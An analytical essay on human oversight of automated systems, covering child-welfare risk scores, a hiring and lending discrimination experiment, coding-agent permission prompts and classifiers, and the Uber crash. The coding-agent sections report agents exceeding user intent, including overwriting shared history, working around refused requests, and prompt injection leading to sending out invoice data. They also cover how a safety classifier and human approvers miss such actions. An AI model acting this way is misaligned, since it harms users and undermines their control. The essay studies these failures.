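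The study can't show that anyone noticed an error. Screeners who judged mainly by the call and the family's history would produce the same pattern, because they would investigate more of the dangerous cases whatever score the tool displayed. The children would be just as protected, but by the screeners' independent judgement rather than by any skill at auditing scores. The comparison also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from the tool's own correct calculation, so it misses cases where the tool gets a family's risk wrong using accurate data.

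### Choosing applicants with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a different kind of error, in which the system works as built but discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

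The researchers first had 528 members of the public, the "applicants", do two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. Each professional then picked one applicant from each of twelve pairs, to hire for the adding task or to lend to. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

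The researchers assigned the professionals to three groups. One had no AI, one had advice from a "generic" AI that used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, and one had advice from a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. They told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

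That warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. However, both systems had little influence on their choices. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were far apart, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, the same rate they would have reached by following the AI in one choice out of ten and tossing a coin for the rest. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) puts the finding about equal reliance first, which can give the impression that the professionals deferred to both systems. An earlier post by EU Policy Lab (2024) is clearer on this point and reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

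Ignoring it cost them money, as the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), shows:

| Average result | No AI | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid by the borrowers that bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Units repaid by the borrowers the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved by the workers that recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
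| Sums solved by the workers the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection, and the advice didn't help. The table probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers trained it on data from the same applicants and did not keep a separate set for testing. It also shows that participants who wanted to earn as much as possible had more reason to follow the discriminatory system than the fair one. Employers and banks can face the same incentive. In later interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

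The AI's influence was small, but it affected who was chosen. Professionals working without AI somewhat favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, while the discriminatory AI shifted choices towards men and against Italians. The conference paper describes the result as discrimination against women, but the detailed results in the full report show that the preference for women shrank overall and became a bias against women only among male professionals. Italian professionals showed no bias against Italians when working without AI, but developed one when using the discriminatory AI.

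So the overseers left the discrimination uncorrected and added their own. Those who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain gender or nationality chose more applicants from that group, and this effect was about as strong with either AI as without one. German professionals still favoured Germans when using the fair AI, which ignored nationality. An employer that removes gender and nationality from its software but lets managers override it freely may therefore reintroduce some of the bias it removed.

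The experiment only loosely resembles real hiring. Employers don't recruit accountants by guessing from their age and income how fast they add, and the professionals earned only about five euros on average from their choices. The researchers deliberately gave people and AI the same six facts, so a professional who doubted a recommendation had nothing else to check it against, whereas the screeners in Allegheny County could draw on the call and a database. The professionals could still have discounted the discrimination, because the screen showed a separate grade for each characteristic and they could have ignored the ones for gender and nationality. Few participants seem to have done this consistently.

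### Green's argument against oversight policies

Many governments have responded to the dangers of such tools by allowing agencies to use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that this approach has two flaws (Green 2021). In his view, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and the mistaken assumption that they can makes it respectable for an agency to adopt tools it ought to reject.

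Suppose a vendor offers a county a tool that gives low scores to 30 of every 1,000 children in serious danger. The council would never let the tool close calls automatically, and approves it only because the vendor says a screener will make the final decision. If screeners with forty calls a day catch 10 of the 30 errors, 20 children in serious danger are still missed.

The same promise determines who is blamed. When a child is hurt, the file contains a screener's name beside the decision to close the call. The vendor can say it sold an aid to judgement, and the agency can say its rules required human judgement. Green objects that this lets vendors and agencies escape responsibility for choosing the tool, while the front-line worker answers for an error she was in a poor position to catch. Working conditions are part of the problem. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with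 algorithm oversight* (2025), he says the people who review account bans at Google "are on a tight schedule".

He proposes a two-stage process that puts the burden on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. In the example above, the county would have to tell the council that its screeners caught 10 of 30 errors in a test, and the council would have to openly accept that figure or reject the tool.

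Green treats the Allegheny study, the obvious counterexample, as an exception. Such cases do seem rare, but the study also shows that human oversight can limit the harm from a faulty tool, so Green's demand for evidence need not rule out every tool. Green's argument does not justify removing the person either. If the tool had closed low-scoring calls by itself, the fault in its database queries would have left children in danger with no one to notice. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that full automation is risky.

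A more practical objection is that the evidence may not be available before a tool is adopted. Allegheny County could not have produced the 2020 study beforehand, because the study depended on a fault that appeared later. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that an oversight scheme is prone to automation bias. It adds that a provider and the organisation using its system may interpret fairness differently, leaving no agreed correct outcome against which to measure an overseer's errors.

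That difficulty applies to fairness, where an agency has to settle on a standard before it can test anyone. It matters less elsewhere, because Green's proposal doesn't require proof of what an overseer was thinking. A county could test its screeners by putting false scores on some of 300 old calls whose outcomes it knows. The Joint Research Centre collected decisions from 1,411 professionals in about ten weeks, so testing is feasible for a national agency, though a small county might need to share a test with others.

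Agencies could also complain of a double standard, since nobody asks them to prove that their staff decide well without an algorithm. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals who had no AI chose no better than chance and favoured some groups over others. Testing only the tool and its overseers could block a system that is flawed but better than current practice. A test can avoid this by also measuring how staff decide without the tool, as the Joint Research Centre did. Green's requirement that an agency justify using an algorithm at all allows for this comparison.

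Others accept much of this criticism but want to keep human oversight in the law. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, recommends against relying on human oversight where tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the EU AI Act to require such tests. It cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the same evidence that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and asks how to design democratic institutions when overseers cannot be assumed to be reliable. These proposals differ from Green's mainly in how much they leave to public approval. A council vote adds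 legitimacy, but councillors are no better than screeners at judging a risk model, and a vote before adoption cannot address faults that appear later.

### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the fullest summary of the experimental evidence up to mid-2023. It pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

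The researchers expressed every result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. At a g of 0.5, the average performer in the better group does better than about 69% of the other group. People with AI outperformed people alone by a g of 0.64. The combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a g of 0.23.

Which of the two was better to begin with made the largest difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both outcomes with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

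| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, the AI alone would have made 27 mistakes in 100, and 10 remained after people gave their answers, so people must have corrected at least 17. With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong than wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

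This finding is discouraging for the oversight of risk scores. Statistical models tend to beat human experts at predicting what people will do, so these predictions are often among the tasks where combining people with AI made performance worse. The results by type of task are also discouraging. Combinations lost 0.27 where people chose between fixed options, such as granting or refusing, and gained 0.19 where they created something, such as a text or an image, although the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero.

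But there are reasons besides accuracy to have a reviewer. A pooled average gives every mistake the same weight, while a hotline may reasonably accept several needless visits to avoid missing one child in danger. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, the relevant comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, and the AI did help people do better.

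Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for, read and analyse experiments with generative AI, and will keep adding new ones. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
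| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last row for 2026 depends on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, though the results from a second AI agent, from another model family, largely matched those from the first.

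In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no clear difference, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that explained its output. The 2026 analysis also found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, as in the Swedish breast screening trial. The researchers warn that these are exploratory comparisons between experiments that differ in many other ways. Dividing the work would also suit the hotline, where the tool could summarise a family's records and the screener could weigh what the caller said.

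### Experts and paid participants

Many of these experiments used people recruited online, who work quickly for small sums on subjects they know little about. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at whether this explains why some studies find automation bias and others don't. Five of the studies that found it recruited paid online participants for unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their own work. Three tested experts on tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of the bias. Four other studies found no automation bias, and all used experts on realistic tasks.

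Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the reported bias could come from participants who had no reason to check the advice. The pattern is suggestive, but the numbers are small and not entirely reliable, because they report nine studies with automation bias in their survey and then describe ten. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked participants to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. Task difficulty could therefore explain some of the difference between experts and online participants.

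Expertise does not guarantee good use of AI advice either. The radiologists who followed planted ratings were doing their own job, reading mammograms. In the 2024 pooled analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference to the result. In the 2026 version, online workers gained less from AI than other people, possibly because they accepted too much bad advice or ignored good advice.

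The Joint Research Centre's professionals were experts doing an artificial task, and they erred by neglecting the AI rather than deferring to it. Carelessness might explain part of this, since bored participants may click at random instead of always agreeing with the AI. It can't explain all of it, because their choices favoured applicants with better interviews and more education.

An agency deciding how much to trust its own reviewers can probably learn more from the Allegheny screeners' circumstances than from their job title. The screeners had information that the tool lacked, and they knew how to use it. An insurance clerk who sees only the score and its inputs is more like the professionals choosing between strangers, however long she has worked in insurance.

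The screeners' advantage may also be temporary. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived, who have never judged calls without a score, would do as well. If a fifth of the screeners left each year, only about one in ten of those working there in August 2016 would remain ten years later. The county could test this by having new staff judge some old calls with the score hidden and others with a false score, then comparing their decisions with those of the few remaining screeners who had worked without the tool.

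## Developers approving the actions of coding agents

Developers who supervise a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and changes software, have an advantage over an insurance clerk who sees only a score, because they set the task and know what they wanted. But they receive far more approval requests, nearly all of them harmless, and a dangerous request can look much like the rest.

### How a coding agent asks permission

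Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The agent reads the program and changes two files. To run the tests, it then needs a shell command, a typed instruction that can start a program, download something or delete a folder. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer reads the proposed command and approves or rejects it. This is an approval gate, and the developer is in the loop.

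Manual approval was still the default in Claude Code on 24 March 2026, when Anthropic announced an alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions hundreds in a single session. At ten seconds each, 200 requests take 33 minutes, and every one interrupts the developer's other work.

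Many developers avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had created rules that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, they approved 97%. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

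The approval rate alone can't show whether developers are catching dangerous requests. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A developer who approves 97% could be stopping every dangerous request or rejecting 3% of requests at random. The rise in the approval rate since March is also hard to interpret, because newer models may propose fewer bad actions and some users switched to other modes in the meantime.

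Anthropic contrasts users' 3% rejection rate for requests with their 39% rejection rate for plans, in which Claude Code describes what it intends to do. These users clearly don't approve everything by reflex, but they often reject a plan just to improve it. A developer who wants a simpler solution can choose "No, keep planning" without having noticed any danger.

### The test with planted commands

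To measure how many dangerous requests people stop, Anthropic needed requests it knew to be dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

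Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
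| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. Testers caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%. This drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because commands don't become harder to understand as a session goes on. It also suggests that the average overstates how often people stop dangerous commands in long sessions, since three quarters of the prompts in a 200-prompt session come after the fiftieth.

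The test probably understates how well developers protect their own work. The testers had no project to lose, and some may have recognised the command and approved it because deleting a folder in a test environment harms nobody. Their expertise is also uncertain, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption, as quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as Anthropic's own post. One can't tell how many misses came from inattention and how many from ignorance without knowing whether the testers could recognise such commands when asked directly.

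A bigger gap is that Anthropic doesn't give a false rejection rate for either the users or the classifier. Without one, the results don't rule out indiscriminate blocking, since a classifier that blocked everything would also have stopped all 1,053 commands. Figures from ordinary use suggest that neither was rejecting requests indiscriminately. Users reject 3% of all prompts, so they can't be wrongly rejecting much more than 3% of the harmless ones. In Anthropic's March evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions.

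### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit most files inside the project without a check, since the developer can review and undo those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it towards approval. It also doesn't receive the contents of web pages or files the agent has read, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and tries to find a safer approach.

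In the version that Anthropic described in March, a quick filter flags suspicious actions and a slower check then reconsiders them. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

The 17% is based on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Apollo Research, a safety company, has since attacked the classifier, and Anthropic has improved it in response. Its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic cases fell from 12%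 to 7%.

A person could replace the second stage and would see far fewer prompts, because the filter lets through more than nine in ten harmless actions. But to match the classifier, that person would have to stop nearly nine in ten of the dangerous actions that reached them and reject no more than about one in twenty of the harmless ones. No group in the user studies described below did that well.

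The classifier makes more mistakes when the danger depends on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope, such as a request to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program) that didn't specify which ones. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went too far, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Some of the misses were file edits that the classifier never checked, but it also missed 70% of the excessive actions it did check.

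Ji and colleagues chose the requests for their ambiguity and used another Claude model, with human verification, to judge which actions went too far. The miss rate they found therefore doesn't apply to ordinary sessions, and the test predates Anthropic's later changes. But the test does show why the 89% result is inconclusive. The planted commands behind that result were clearly dangerous, so any attentive observer could have rejected them. When a request is ambiguous, only the user knows what she wanted, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

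### The new default and Anthropic's interest in it

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

Auto mode initially stayed optional for enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API, which lets other companies' software connect to it. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Exceptions include organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Users can return to manual approval, and administrators can switch auto mode off.

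Under the new default, the developer moves from in the loop to on the loop for every action the classifier allows. When manual approval returns, she has only a few requests to review, which should help her pay attention. But she may have spent an hour on something else by then, and she has to work out what the agent was doing before she can judge the blocked action.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this change. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on the company's website. Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. A test in which people did well would have been bad for the product. But the company published the 17% miss rate and wrote in March that auto mode is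 not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

Its evidence from real sessions is weaker than the controlled test. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure so he can check each action by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions include more of the work where serious harm is possible, and the comparison would favour auto mode even if manual review were safer.

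Anthropic also cites Gusto's finding that about 10% of sessions contain a block as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 25 actions would contain at least one block even if every action were harmless.

Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which CERT-In also warns about, need similar care. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so there were very few successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

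### Who reads the requests

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems before an agent makes them. That advice assumes people look more closely when more is at stake.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. About 77% said they check more carefully when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

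A third also admitted becoming less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but kept receiving similar requests: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another, with three hours left to deliver a piece of work, said he would read nothing and just test the result. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may only be tired or facing a deadline.

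These are self-reports from volunteers, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), suggests that higher stakes do not necessarily lead to closer review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, which could injure someone if they failed, also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers did for six of seven types of action.

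Developers who have seen agents go wrong may be more honest about their habits, so neither result shows that knowing about risks makes people careless. But an organisation can't assume that staff who know the risks will slow down at the right moment.

### Plans, actions and results

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not necessarily review the agents' actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

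The explanation may be that approving a plan, an action and a finished result are three different tasks:

| Developer approves | What she sees | What she can judge well | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | A description in words, before any changes | Whether the agent has understood the task | What the individual commands will do |
| An action | Usually one command | Whether it is plainly destructive | Its effect on these particular files, and its connection to earlier steps |
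| A result | The changed code | Whether the code does what she wanted | Anything the agent did that left no trace in the code |

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug that made an online shop charge customers twice. The developer can compare the old code with the new and run the program to check that the bug is gone. But this review won't show whether the agent opened a file of customer passwords along the way, and it can't restore any order records the agent deleted.

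A request to approve an action comes early enough to prevent such harm, but it often gives the developer too little information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes clearing out old build files and recompiling a program. Whether that command is harmful can depend on the tools and files in the project. Yet most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Requests to approve plans and file edits come with better information, but developers receive requests to run commands most often.

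In one encouraging exception, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Perhaps careful developers both inspect the comparisons and reject risky actions, or perhaps having something concrete to inspect encourages a closer look.

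Rejecting an action can be ambiguous too. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on in a different way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. A developer who rejects a command may object to the command or to its purpose, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't record which.

Reviewing plans avoids some of these problems because there are fewer plans to read and they are in plain language. In Claude Code, however, a developer can approve a plan and switch to auto mode with the same choice, so the plan may be the last thing she reads before the agent finishes. Because no study here measured how often people notice a dangerous plan, the 39% rejection rate justifies testing plan approval but not yet relying on it.

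### Harmless steps that add up

Even a developer who understands every command can miss harm that builds up over several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work, in which a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

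The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. They gave each group of 20 a different prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
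| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

In the last prompt of the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. She has to compare this with the instruction herself, and she can follow links to check the steps behind the statement.

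About three quarters of the improvement came from giving people more information, first the exact details of the action and then the instruction and the log. The statement of consequences may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Both groups approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

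Better prompts also slow people down and lead them to reject more harmless requests. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, then at the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the statement of consequences would stop about three more unsafe requests. People would also reject 58 more harmless ones and, at the median times, spend nearly five more hours deciding. The tradeoff would be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for opening files.

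The study can't give reliable rates for software developers because the participants were unpaid and the tasks involved email, documents and purchasing. As in the experiments with doctors, errors were also far more common than in ordinary work, where reviewers would probably reject fewer requests of both kinds.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the history-tracking software as an automatic gate, with no person involved. In 240 runs with malicious instructions, it cut the number of runs in which the agent did something unsafe from 110 to 13. In 240 harmless runs, the number of completed tasks fell from 214 to 206. These results came from two small models with a complete record of their actions. When parts of the record were missing, the gate blocked much more harmless work. The researchers suggest that people should decide the cases in which the software lacks evidence, which would leave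 them far fewer requests to review.

### Deciding in advance

Letting people set rules before the agent starts can also reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this with two alternatives in an experiment where 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

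One group approved every action. A second group had an AI model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the group. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

People who approved every action stopped 60% of those that went too far and rejected about 6% of the necessary ones. These rates are close to those of the reviewer in the first section's arithmetic. People with the AI model stopped 54% of the actions that went too far, and people who wrote their own rules stopped only 40%. The rules reduced approval requests from 18 to about 11, but writing them took up most of the time saved.

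The rules protected people poorly because most of them only deferred the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Even for private information, which no task required, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

Some of these approvals were surely deliberate. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which it had not been told to do but many travellers would welcome. Yan's measure counts that as a failure of protection, although a user who knowingly agrees to an extra service has not overlooked anything. But participants had said beforehand how they wanted the assistant to handle particular actions. When later asked to approve 56 excessive actions to which they had answered "never", they approved 24.

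Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a familiar recipient but asking before messaging a new one. Developers can already write rules for particular commands, and well-chosen rules would leave them fewer prompts to answer. They would still need to choose "never" for actions they don't want under any circumstances, because "ask" protects them only if they read the request carefully.

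The group with the AI model had the same weakness. The model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code's classifier avoids this at first by blocking the action itself and having the agent look for another way. After repeated blocks, however, manual approval returns, and the outcome again depends on how carefully the developer reads each request.

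## A safety driver supervising a self-driving car

A car travelling at 45 miles per hour can't wait for a person to answer, as a coding agent in manual mode does, so its supervisor has to be on the loop, watching the road and ready to take over. Uber used this arrangement to test self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

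### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo with Uber's self-driving system and a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
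|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Changes this to "other", an unknown object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | |
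| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking towards the car's lane. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's training course prepared safety drivers for this.

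Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software first checked the hazard and left the driver time to take over, but it didn't alert her when the second began. After that, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision within the limits Uber had set. Braking within those limits couldn't prevent this collision, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

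Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's driving system was active, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. That left the driver as the only safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

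### The driver and her employer

Phone records show that a television show was streaming on the driver's phone for the whole trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction.

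The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

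Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then removed the second person to run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for the driver to do. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person could have seen Herzberg, and the driver would have found it awkward to watch television in front of a colleague.

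Uber could have discovered that the driver often looked away from the road, because every test car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 drivers. Each supervisor could have watched one random minute from each of 16 drivers in about a quarter of an hour a week, and would probably have noticed a driver who spent a third of her time looking down.

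Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Uber usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so other drivers probably broke the rule too. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe driver, whom Uber had rewarded in late 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

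I think the board was too lenient on Uber in how it ranked the blame. The driver broke a clear rule, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the death. But Uber made safety depend on one person paying attention for hours at a time, and decades of research had shown that attention fails under those conditions.

### Why attention fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge described the problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Citing Mackworth's 1950 experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Later research cited by the NTSB found that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails, so making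 a system more reliable can make its monitor less effective. The testers who approved a coding agent's commands also became less watchful as their sessions went on.

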